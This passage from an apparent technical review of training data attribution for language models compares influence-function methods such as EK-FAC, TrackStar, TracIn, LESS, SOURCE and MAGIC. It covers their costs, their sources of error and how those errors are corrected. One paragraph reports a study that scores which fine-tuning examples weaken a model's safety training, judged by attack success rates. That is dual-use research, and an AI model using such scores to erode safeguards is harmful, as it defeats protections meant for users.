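The best method depends largely on how many queries there are. Quirke and colleagues timed TrackStar, EK-FAC and gradient cosine similarity in their Bergson library, using one GPU and a model with 160 million parameters. They ran only one query, so all the work of computing the documents' gradients went toward answering it. For many queries, they recommend storing gradients that every query can reuse, and they consider TrackStar the most suitable for large corpora because it compresses the gradients first.

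For a few queries chosen in advance, Bergson can instead score each document as it computes that document's gradient and save only the score. This needs little storage and no lossy compression. The choice of curvature approximation also limits the size of the model. On one machine with eight GPUs, the library could handle a 72-billion-parameter model with plain dot products, but only a 14-billion-parameter one with EK-FAC.

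Choe and colleagues' timings show how much time a store can save. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens of text, or about two million 512-token documents.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Document–query pairs scored per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |
| GPU time to score 256 queries | 11,300 hours | About 2 hours |

At LoGra's reported speed, building its store takes about 60 hours on one GPU, and each query after that takes about 25 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors LoGra, because EK-FAC processed only four queries at a time and recomputed every document's gradient for each group. If EK-FAC could batch all 256 queries into one pass without slowing it down, it would need about 180 hours.

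LoGra may be faster than EK-FAC even for a single query, because it never forms the full gradients. The main reason to use EK-FAC for a few important queries is its accuracy. In Li and colleagues' test, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.394, and no compressed method exceeded 0.343.

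## Which properties of documents distort the scores?

Some errors in attribution scores come from the documents themselves, so a larger index or a more accurate curvature matrix doesn't remove them. A web page can rank near the top for unrelated queries because it is long or strange, while a document that taught the model a fact can score close to zero. Corrections exist for most of these problems, but several also change what the score measures.

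### Documents with large gradients

The influence score is a dot product, so it depends on the size of a document's gradient as well as its direction. Text that the model predicts badly tends to have a large gradient, and can score highly even if only a small part of that gradient relates to the query. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the curvature is the same in both directions:

| | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
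|---|---|---|---|
| Document C | (3, 40) | 3 | 0.07 |
| Document D | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.00 |

The dot product ranks C first, although nearly all of C's gradient points elsewhere. Unit normalisation scales every gradient to length one, so the dot product becomes the cosine similarity, which ranks D first.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often influence functions rank the same training examples highest. They trained a logistic regression model on handwritten digits and found the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images. These included only 2,704 different images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of just 0.17. In a network that predicted the language of surnames, the most influential training names for classifying "Vasyukov" as Russian were all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese.

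Their remedy, relative influence, asks which example could change the query most if reweighting it could change the model only by a fixed amount. Changing an example's weight by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $\epsilon\,\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|$. If they may move by at most $\delta$, the largest allowed $\epsilon$ is $\delta/\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|$, so the best example maximises the size of

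$$\frac{\mathrm{score}(z,q)}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|}.$$

A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{score}(z,q)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{score}(z,z)}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{score}(z,z)$ is the example's self-influence, meaning its influence on the model's prediction of that same example. Dividing by its square root gives the same ranking as multiplying the gradients by $H^{-1/2}$ and then scaling them to unit length, as TrackStar does. With either version, the 10,000 test images had more than 8,500 different top images, with an average probability of about 0.93. The top names for "Vasyukov" now all ended in "kov".

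Barshan and colleagues also tested whether training images chosen by relative influence affect the prediction less than those chosen by ordinary influence. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top training image under each measure and retrained the model. The test image's loss changed by an average of 0.0106 for ordinary influence and about 0.0085 for relative influence, a difference well within the margin of error. But removing the images chosen by relative influence moved the parameters only a tenth as much, so it changed the rest of the model far less.

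Normalised scores no longer estimate how much removing a document would change the model's result on the query, so their sum doesn't predict the effect of removing a group of documents. Normalising also hides outliers that a researcher may want to find, such as mislabelled examples. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, ranked a classifier's training images by self-influence and found 94% of the wrong labels in the top 20%.

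Long documents can have larger or smaller gradients than short ones, depending on whether a program adds or averages the gradients of their tokens. The sum over $T$ tokens grows in proportion to $T$ when the gradients all point the same way and to $\sqrt{T}$ when their directions are unrelated. In an average, unrelated gradients partly cancel, so short texts tend to have larger gradients. Chang and colleagues add the gradients, and without unit normalisation their searches often returned long, irrelevant passages. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also gives the effect of length on gradient size as the reason that LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses cosine similarity.

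*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports the opposite bias in a score for how much each fine-tuning example weakens a model's safety training. Without normalisation, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples had replies averaging only 12 tokens. But fine-tuning on 1,000 replies that averaged 3 tokens gave the lowest rate of successful attacks among five groups sorted by length, so short replies were not especially harmful. The paper corrects for this bias by normalising separately within each module of the network. Normalisation can also create a length bias by favouring very short sentences.

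### Single tokens that dominate a document

Normalising a document's whole gradient doesn't help if one irrelevant token supplies most of it. Suppose document D also contains an unusual serial number with gradient (0, 40). D's total gradient becomes (2, 40), and its cosine similarity with the query falls from 1 to 0.05.

Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, normalise each token's gradient first and then normalise the sum. With $A(v) = v/\|v\|$, their adjusted influence is

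$$\nabla L(q)^\top A\Big(\sum_{j} A\big(\nabla \ell(z_j)\big)\Big),$$

where $\ell(z_j)$ is the loss on the document's $j$-th token. For D, the two tokens become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine similarity rises to 0.71. The method uses no curvature matrix.

Liu and Yang argue that influence estimates are less accurate for tokens with large gradients. In a logistic regression model, the error in the predicted parameters grew in proportion to the size of the example's gradient. This is weak evidence on its own, because a 20% error on every example would produce the same pattern. Their retraining results are more convincing. Removing some training examples that ranked highly because of such tokens had almost no effect.

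They tested the method on biographies of invented people. They asked the trained model for someone's date of birth, email, phone number or address, and counted how often the top-ranked document was that person's biography. On the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the success rate was 96% for adjusted influence, 22% for relative influence, 12% for gradient cosine similarity and 9% for EK-FAC. Normalising the tokens alone gave 94%, so the second normalisation added little.

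In a harder version, the model had to combine two facts, such as which festival a person was born on and the date of that festival. Adjusted influence found the expected biography in 50% of cases, compared with 17% for relative influence. But leave-one-out retraining identified that biography as the most influential document for only 13% of correct answers. A method can therefore do well on this test by finding the document about the right person, even if another document had more influence.

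Per-token normalisation also has a drawback. A token that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a tiny gradient because the model has little left to learn from it, but after normalisation it counts as much as a token that the model is still learning.

A related problem explains much of TRAK's poor result when Chang and colleagues used it to search 19.6 million sentences. TRAK's gradient of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals the gradient of $\log p$ divided by $1-p$, which makes it 100 times larger for a token with probability 0.99. Multiplying each token's gradient by its own $1-p$ would cancel the effect, but TRAK multiplies the whole document's gradient by one average value, so high-probability tokens can dominate. In a test of this choice alone, using one factor per document instead of one per token lowered the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 0.122 to 0.001.

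Repetition is harder to correct. The model wrongly completed "Présent is in the following language:" with "English", and the third-ranked passage for that answer repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" many times. Chang and colleagues suspect that the effects of slightly relevant statements add up across a passage. Unit normalisation removes the gradient's extra size, but the repeated statement still determines its direction. Yu and colleagues score each token separately and add up only the highest scores, which improved attribution in their benchmark. This should also limit how much a passage can gain from repetition.

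### Wording that all the queries share

Test queries often share a template, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". The template contributes a similar component to every query's gradient. Chang and colleagues found that the same documents kept appearing for different facts because those documents resembled the template.

In one of its two corrections for unusually large gradient components, TrackStar divides each entry of a gradient by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is a running average of that parameter's squared gradient. The optimiser, the program that updates the parameters during training, already keeps these averages, so the correction needs little extra computation. It amounts to a diagonal approximation of the curvature. TrackStar applies it before random projection, while it can still adjust each parameter separately.

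The second correction targets the template itself. TrackStar computes one curvature matrix from the training documents' projected gradients and another from the queries' gradients, and mixes them:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{train}}.$$

It then multiplies every gradient by $R^{-1/2}$ and scales the result to length one. Directions that are strong in all the queries have large values in $R_{\text{queries}}$, so they contribute less to the scores.

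For example, suppose the queries' gradients have size 10 along a template direction and 1 along a fact direction. The entries of $R_{\text{queries}}$ are then 100 and 1. If both entries of $R_{\text{train}}$ are 1 and $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixed entries are 90.1 and 1.

| Document | Gradient | Cosine similarity using $R_{\text{train}}$ | Cosine similarity using the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the template only | (1, 0) | 0.995 | 0.73 |
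| States the fact in the template's words | (1, 1) | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With the mixture, the document containing the fact ranks first. Using $R_{\text{queries}}$ alone would give too much weight to directions that hardly occur in the queries. A direction with an entry of 0.0001 would count 10,000 times as much as one with an entry of 1. With too few queries, the matrix might not have an inverse. Chang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that the correction reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest query directions out of 65,536. This gave $\lambda = 0.90$ for Wikipedia sentences and $\lambda = 0.99$ for the web corpus, whose longer passages have larger gradients.

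The mixed matrix makes each score depend on the other queries in the set. It also removes some real influence, because a document that teaches the model to complete "is located in the following country:" with a country name does make the right answer more likely. Choosing which directions to reduce is partly a judgement about what the researcher wants to explain.

Chang and colleagues tested each correction on the 8-billion-parameter model by searching the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for about 5,400 facts.

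| Version | MRR | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.064 | 11.4% | +0.35% |
| Unit normalisation | 0.266 | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| Unit normalisation and $V$ | 0.300 | 41.3% | +0.71% |
| Unit normalisation and $R_{\text{train}}$ | 0.290 | 39.9% | +0.85% |
| Unit normalisation, $V$ and $R_{\text{train}}$ | 0.295 | 40.6% | +0.87% |
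| TrackStar (unit normalisation, $V$ and mixed $R$) | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |

Unit normalisation accounts for two-thirds of the total rise in MRR. Adding $V$ to $R_{\text{train}}$ changes little, presumably because both correct for curvature. The mixed matrix mainly helps find sentences that state the fact, and increases the tail-patch score only slightly.

Normalisation nearly doubled the tail-patch score, though it could have lowered it, since the score doesn't penalise documents for changing the rest of the model. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise from documents with large gradients, which had high scores but did not raise the target's probability much. In a search of all 365 million web passages with the correction by $V$, adding unit normalisation raised the MRR from 0.003 to 0.252 and the tail-patch score from 0.04% to 1.95%.

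### Facts that the model learned early

A document's gradient at the end of training shows what the model could still learn from it, which may be very little. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its raw output score is $1-p$, which is 0.7 when $p = 0.3$ but only 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. If the model has already learned a fact from a document, the document can therefore have almost no gradient left for that fact. This problem is known as saturation.

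Saturation in the documents affects the ranking, but saturation that only makes the query's gradient smaller doesn't, because it shrinks every document's score by the same factor. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar returned fewer supporting passages for facts that appeared at least 10,000 times in the corpus than for moderately common ones. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. They suggest saturation as one cause, along with faulty queries such as "City is located in the following country".

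Saturation also lowers tail-patch scores. An extra training step on a sentence that states the fact raised the target's probability by 1.10% on average when the model had been wrong, but only by 0.32% when it had been right.

Unit normalisation only partly solves this problem. It enlarges a document's whole gradient, so a saturated sentence still contributes little compared with the rest of the text. Gradients from several earlier checkpoints can capture the sentence's fact before the model has fully learned it.

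### Knowledge from before fine-tuning

When researchers study fine-tuning, some of a document's score may reflect what the model learned in pretraining. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, treat this as one of two "fitting errors". The other is that scores vary with how far fine-tuning has progressed. Their correction averages the score over the models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ saved after each pass through the data and subtracts the score from the base model $\theta_0$:

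$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{score}_{\theta_i}(z,q) - \beta\,\mathrm{score}_{\theta_0}(z,q).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much of the base model's score to subtract. Suppose one document's score is 5.0 in the base model and averages 5.5 during fine-tuning, while another document's score rises from 0.2 to 2.0. With $\beta = 1$, their corrected scores are 0.5 and 1.8, so the second document now ranks first. The full method also compares scores for outputs with and without the error under investigation.

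Wu and colleagues tested the correction by planting errors in news summaries, for example by changing "England" to "China". They fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each and tried to find the altered examples. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered example ranks above an unaltered one, so guessing gives 50%. Across the three models and four kinds of error, the AUC of the corrected scores averaged about 90%. For "England" to "China" on LLaMA2-7B, the AUC was 93% for the full method, 78% for BM25 and 59% for TRAK. The full method's AUC fell to 85% without averaging and 68% without subtracting the base model's score.

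The subtraction may suit this test especially well, because the planted errors were new to the base model. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the corrected scores predict retraining better. The method requires gradients from the base model and every saved model. It has no direct equivalent for pretraining, because pretraining starts from random parameters, with no earlier knowledge to subtract.

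### Duplicates and group effects

Influence estimates can badly understate the effect of removing every copy of a duplicated document. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of a document. Each copy pulls a parameter towards 1 with curvature 1, while a weak penalty with curvature 0.1 pulls it towards 0. With both copies, the parameter settles at $2/2.1 \approx 0.952$.

| Copies removed | Actual fall in the parameter | Sum of influence estimates |
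|---|---|---|
| One | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Both | 0.952 | 0.045 |

The model fits both copies well, so each has a gradient of only −0.048. Dividing the gradient's magnitude by the total curvature of 2.1 gives an estimated effect of 0.023 per copy. The sum of the two estimates is too small by a factor of 21, because removing both copies also removes most of the curvature. The Newton step uses the remaining curvature of 0.1 and gives the correct answer.

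Leave-one-out retraining also underestimates the influence of duplicated documents, because removing any one copy has little effect. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes a similar problem in memorisation research, where a document's influence on itself can be misleading if the corpus contains near-duplicates. The paper recommends looking at how all the training documents influence the text. Yu and colleagues found that redundancy lowers attribution performance even when every fact is invented, so that the model could only have learned a fact from the documents that state it.

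In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) found that removing one image from an image generator's training data had less effect as the dataset grew. They suggest that redundancy is the cause, but did not test language models.

Adding up influence scores can be inaccurate even when a group contains no duplicates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard estimate uses two linear approximations, one for how removing the group changes the parameters and one for how that change affects the result on the query. Neither includes a term for pairs of documents, so the estimate can't show that two documents are redundant or that neither is much use without the other. The paper develops an approximation that includes these interactions.

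Sums can still rank groups well, as Koh, Ang and colleagues found for regularised logistic regression. But a total near zero could come from a hundred irrelevant documents, or from fifty that make an output more likely and fifty that make it less likely. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measure how much the members of a group differ and find that the standard estimate tends to be less accurate for more varied groups. Their correction uses this variation and predicts group effects better than the plain sum. It takes more computation, though simplified versions reduce the amount. Choi, Heo and colleagues tested its predictions against the proximal Bregman response function, so the improvement may not carry over to full retraining.

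## What is gained by tracing influence through the training run?

The final checkpoint doesn't show when the model saw a document or what it learned afterwards, and both affect how much the document matters. For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and trains for one step on the number 2 and then one on the number 6. As in the example of the mean, the loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. With a step size of 0.5, each step moves $\theta$ halfway towards the number, so $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1 and then to 3.5.

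Without the 2, $\theta$ would have gone from 0 to 3, so the 2 raised the final value by 0.5. The influence function at the final value estimates the effect as −0.75, which has the wrong sign, because 2 is below 3.5 and would pull $\theta$ down if training continued. The effect of an example also depends on when it was used. Leaving out the 6 lowers the final value by 2.5 if the 6 came last, but only by 1.5 if it came first.

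| Effect on the final value of $\theta$ | The 2, seen first | The 6, seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Influence function at the final value | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| TracIn | 1 | 2.5 |
| Exact unrolling | 0.5 | 2.5 |

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that a method that uses only the final model must give two identical documents the same score, even if one appeared at the start of training and the other near the end.

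### TracIn adds up the effects of single steps

TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starts from one training step. Training on document $z$ with step size $\eta_t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. If the step is small, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement:

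$$L(q,\theta_{t+1}) - L(q,\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

A lower loss means the output is more likely, so the document's score is the right-hand side without the minus sign, summed over every step that used the document. When a step uses a batch of $b$ documents, each document's term is divided by $b$.

For one small step the approximation is good. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. But the sum needs the parameters at every step, which few training runs save. The practical version uses $k$ checkpoints and treats the document as if the model had trained on it once at each:

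$$\mathrm{score}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_i)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

Different checkpoints contain different information. Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to a tenth of the images in a dataset and used the scores to look for the mislabelled images. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more of the trucks with the 150th, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. On the digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint. By the end of training the loss has flattened and the gradients are small, which is the saturation problem again. The researchers therefore recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling quickly.

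With checkpoints, identical documents again get identical scores. That may be an advantage, since chance determines which copy comes first in training.

TracIn ignores how later steps alter the effect of an earlier one. In the example, it gives the 2 a score of 1 because the 2 moved $\theta$ by 1. The next step then moved $\theta$ halfway to 6, which halved the earlier shift. In general, as in the earlier unrolling formula, each later step multiplies a shift by $I-\eta H$. With a step size of 0.001, a shift along a direction of curvature 100 shrinks by 10% per step, so only 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. Along a direction of curvature 1, 95% is left. TracIn counts both shifts in full, so it overrates documents whose effect training soon undoes.

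Garima and colleagues defend this by saying they ask a different question, about what lowered the loss during training. One clear benefit of their version is that it still credits duplicated documents, even though removing one copy may change almost nothing.

### LESS adapts the calculation to Adam

TracIn's formula assumes that each step follows the gradient directly, but most language models train with an optimiser called Adam. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it moves the parameters in proportion to

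$$\Gamma = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A gradient entry of 1 therefore causes a small movement in a parameter whose gradients are usually around 10, and a much larger one in a parameter whose gradients are usually around 0.1.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, replace the document's gradient with the step that Adam would take after seeing the document:

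$$\mathrm{score}(z,q) = \sum_{i}\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big).$$

Xia and colleagues use the influence score to choose fine-tuning data for a particular task, such as answering questions in several languages. The score requires checkpoints and Adam's averages from a training run, but the data for that run hasn't been chosen yet. So they first do a warm-up run, in which they fine-tune small add-on matrices on a random 5% of the data for four passes and save a checkpoint after each pass. Then they compute a projected gradient with 8,192 numbers for each of about 270,000 candidate examples and keep the 5% with the highest scores.

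Models trained on the 5% of the data that LESS selected often did better than models trained on all of it. So the scores are useful for choosing data, but this result doesn't show that they predict the effect of removing a given example. Like TracIn, LESS treats each training step separately and ignores how later steps change its effect.

### SOURCE approximates the later steps

Exact unrolling multiplies a document's effect at each step by a factor $I-\eta H$ for every later step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the curvature, so it needs the parameters and the curvature throughout training. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) said they knew of no case where exact unrolling had been used on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average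 gradient, curvature and step size as constant within each.

Take a segment of $K$ steps with step size $\eta$, and a direction with curvature $\sigma$. Two quantities describe what happens along that direction:

$$S(\sigma) = e^{-\eta K\sigma}, \qquad R(\sigma) = \frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

$S$ is the share of an earlier shift that survives the segment. $R$ is the size of the shift that a document builds up during the segment, per unit of gradient. The score is

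$$\mathrm{score}(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} S_{n}\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,R_\ell\,g_\ell,$$

where $n$ is the number of segments, $\theta_T$ is the final set of parameters and $g_\ell$ is the document's average gradient in segment $\ell$. Each term takes the shift from one segment and shrinks it through all the later ones.

With only one segment, SOURCE almost reduces to the ordinary damped influence function. For 100 steps of size 0.1, $R$ is 1.0 at a curvature of 1, and 9.5 at a curvature of 0.01. The damped formula $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K) = 0.1$ gives 0.91 and 9.1. On this account, the length of the run and the step size determine the damping that researchers usually tune by hand.

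Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. A faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, so its computation grows with the number of segments rather than the number of checkpoints. If the curvature changes quickly, using more segments should make the scores more accurate, but it also takes more computation and memory.

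SOURCE can be computed without recording where in a segment the model trained on a document, because it estimates an average over possible batch orders. It can also treat training stages separately. If a model trains on one dataset and then another, a document from the first dataset contributes $S_2R_1g_1$, which accounts for any forgetting the second stage caused.

### MAGIC works backwards through every step

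MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, differentiates through the actual training steps, so it needs no approximation to the curvature. It works on training states, which contain the parameters and the optimiser's running averages. For each query, the program

1. trains the model in a way that lets it recover every state later;
2. computes the gradient of the query with respect to the final state;
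3. goes back one step, and uses this gradient to work out how the weight of each document in that step's batch affected the query;
4. converts the gradient into one with respect to the previous state;
5. repeats the last two steps until it reaches the start of training, and adds up each document's contributions.

A single backward pass through the training run scores all the documents. In the example with 2 and 6, the query is the final $\theta$, so the gradient starts at 1. The step on 6 moved $\theta$ by 2.5, so 6 gets a score of $2.5 \times 1 = 2.5$. That step also halved any earlier change to $\theta$, so the gradient becomes 0.5 as it passes back. The step on 2 moved $\theta$ by 1, so 2 gets a score of $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

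Storing every state is impractical for a large model. With Adam, each state holds three numbers per parameter, so 1,024 states of a model with a billion parameters would take about 12 terabytes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and reruns training from them to recover the rest. This requires training to be exactly repeatable. REPLAY splits the run into $k$ segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then splits the segments again, beginning with the last. For $T$ steps it stores roughly $k\log_k T$ states and does the work of $1+\log_k T$ training runs, plus the differentiation. With 1,024 steps and $k=32$, that is about 64 states and three runs. In a variant by Quirke and colleagues, computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but storage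 grows with the square root of that number.

In practice, one MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Unlike EK-FAC, MAGIC repeats most of its work for each query because its backward pass starts from the query, so a thousand queries would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. For a single query, MAGIC can still take less compute, and on a small image classifier it was faster than both EK-FAC and TRAK.

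In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for many queries. A backward pass can start from any weighted mixture of query gradients, and it returns the same mixture of their scores. The researchers run a limited number of mixtures and combine the results to approximate each query's scores, using one extra forward calculation per pass to find the right combination.

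This saves computation but loses a lot of accuracy. On a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, a separate pass for each of 500 queries gave an LDS of 0.995. The best version had an LDS of 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing mixtures to minimise the total error in the scores, but this gave a lower LDS. Queries with large scores dominate the total error, while the LDS gives every query the same weight.

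### Why training has to be smooth

MAGIC's derivative is exact at the original document weights, but predicting the effect of removing a document means extending that derivative in a straight line from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0. This works only if training is smooth, meaning the derivative changes slowly as the weights change, so that doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles the effect.

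Standard training often isn't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues frequently got infinite derivatives from it. They measure smoothness by training three times, with the weights moved by 0, $h$ and $2h$ in some direction $v$:

$$\frac{\big|f(w+2hv)-2f(w+hv)+f(w)\big|}{h^2}.$$

The result is zero if the three values lie on a straight line, and large if the effect bends sharply.

Researchers can often make training smoother by changing its settings. Adam's square root is one likely source of roughness, because its slope becomes infinite as the average squared gradient approaches zero. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant under the root, and Quirke and colleagues describe the scores as sensitive to that constant. Researchers can also train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't score the data from those steps. With any of these changes,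 the scores describe the modified training run, which may differ from the one that produced the model of interest.

Long runs are harder still. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and four kinds of invented arithmetic data. In a run of 30,518 steps on a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the whole run, which is more than ordinary 32-bit numbers can hold. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

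Limiting the size of the gradient made all the scores finite but didn't make them accurate. Their LDS was 0.17 for one random seed and 0.22 for another. Neither was statistically distinguishable from chance, though each test used only 12 subsets. In a model with 152 million parameters, the median LDS over 100-step windows was at least 0.86. In the smaller model, the LDS over a 400-step window was −0.08, although the batch size had also changed.

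MAGIC's near-perfect results on language models come from fine-tuning, and a derivative that works for fine-tuning may fail over a full pretraining run. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) differentiates through segments of training instead of whole runs to learn data weights for larger models.

### Explaining one run or the average run

MAGIC explains one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice in training, so in principle randomness adds no error to the predictions. When they remove a document, the other documents keep their places in the batches.

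A method that is accurate for single runs can also predict the average across runs if its results are averaged over several seeds. But a method that predicts the average perfectly can still be wrong about the particular model someone uses. An investigator who wants to know why a deployed model gave an answer should therefore prefer scores for that model's own run, while someone choosing data for the next model needs the average.

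The same text can have very different influence in different training runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser, and the rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Even an accurate score for one run may therefore be almost no help in predicting the block's effect in another.

Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently two to three times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the corpus, but they were just as common among the most harmful 5%. When the researchers removed a large set of worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples shared the test's format, so the format instead of the arithmetic may explain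 some of this effect.

### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors in methods that follow the training run. They compared the methods' estimates with the actual effect of removing an example from a single training step and rerunning the remaining steps. They separate three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, the linear approximation, and computing effects such as rounding, which were small.

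The largest mismatch came from the optimiser. Earlier methods assumed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step follows the batch gradient directly, even when the model was trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The researchers' correction, AdamW-influence, changes the gradient at the step where the example appeared and follows the effect through the parameters and AdamW's two running averages. The next table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes) they tested.

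| Model | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but some of the largest relative gains were in settings where the scores remained poor. A high learning rate makes each step larger, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. Errors also accumulate over the steps after an example is seen, so estimates were most accurate for examples seen near the end of training.

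Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates the error in each example's score without retraining. On two models that classify digits, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the error. A researcher could use them to set aside the least reliable scores. The formula requires one extra calculation with the Hessian per step.

To choose data while a model trains, they suggest scoring each candidate by its predicted effect $K$ steps later. A small $K$ misses longer-term effects, but error accumulates as $K$ grows. On a digit classifier, the best of the four values they tried rose from 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 to 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking a few steps ahead worked at least as well as choosing data from scores over an entire earlier run. The largest model tested had about a billion parameters, and the study did not test MAGIC, which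 already differentiates through the real optimiser.

### Linking a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

A fine-tuned model's answer may depend mainly on knowledge from pretraining. In that case, it is questionable to apply the ordinary influence function to the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning has moved the parameters away from where pretraining left them. If fine-tuning replaced the output layer, the formula can be undefined because the model no longer predicts the next token.

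Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, connect the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters $\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}$:

$$\theta^{\mathrm{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\mathrm{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}\|^2.$$

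If reweighting a pretraining document shifts $\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}$ by $\delta$, setting the gradient of this objective to zero shows that the fine-tuned parameters shift by $\alpha(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\delta$. With $\alpha=1$, a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature 9 keeps a tenth of the shift, and a flat direction keeps all of it. Leaving out the constant $\alpha$, the score is

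$$\nabla L(q,\theta^{\mathrm{ft}})^\top (H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1} H_{\mathrm{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}).$$

Each gradient now comes from the model it belongs to. In practice, Bao and colleagues replace both Hessians with damped EK-FAC approximations. To check the assumption that the fine-tuned model stays close to the pretrained one, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights of two public models, and found a distance of at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. This shows that the models stayed close, but not that fine-tuning behaved as if it had the penalty.

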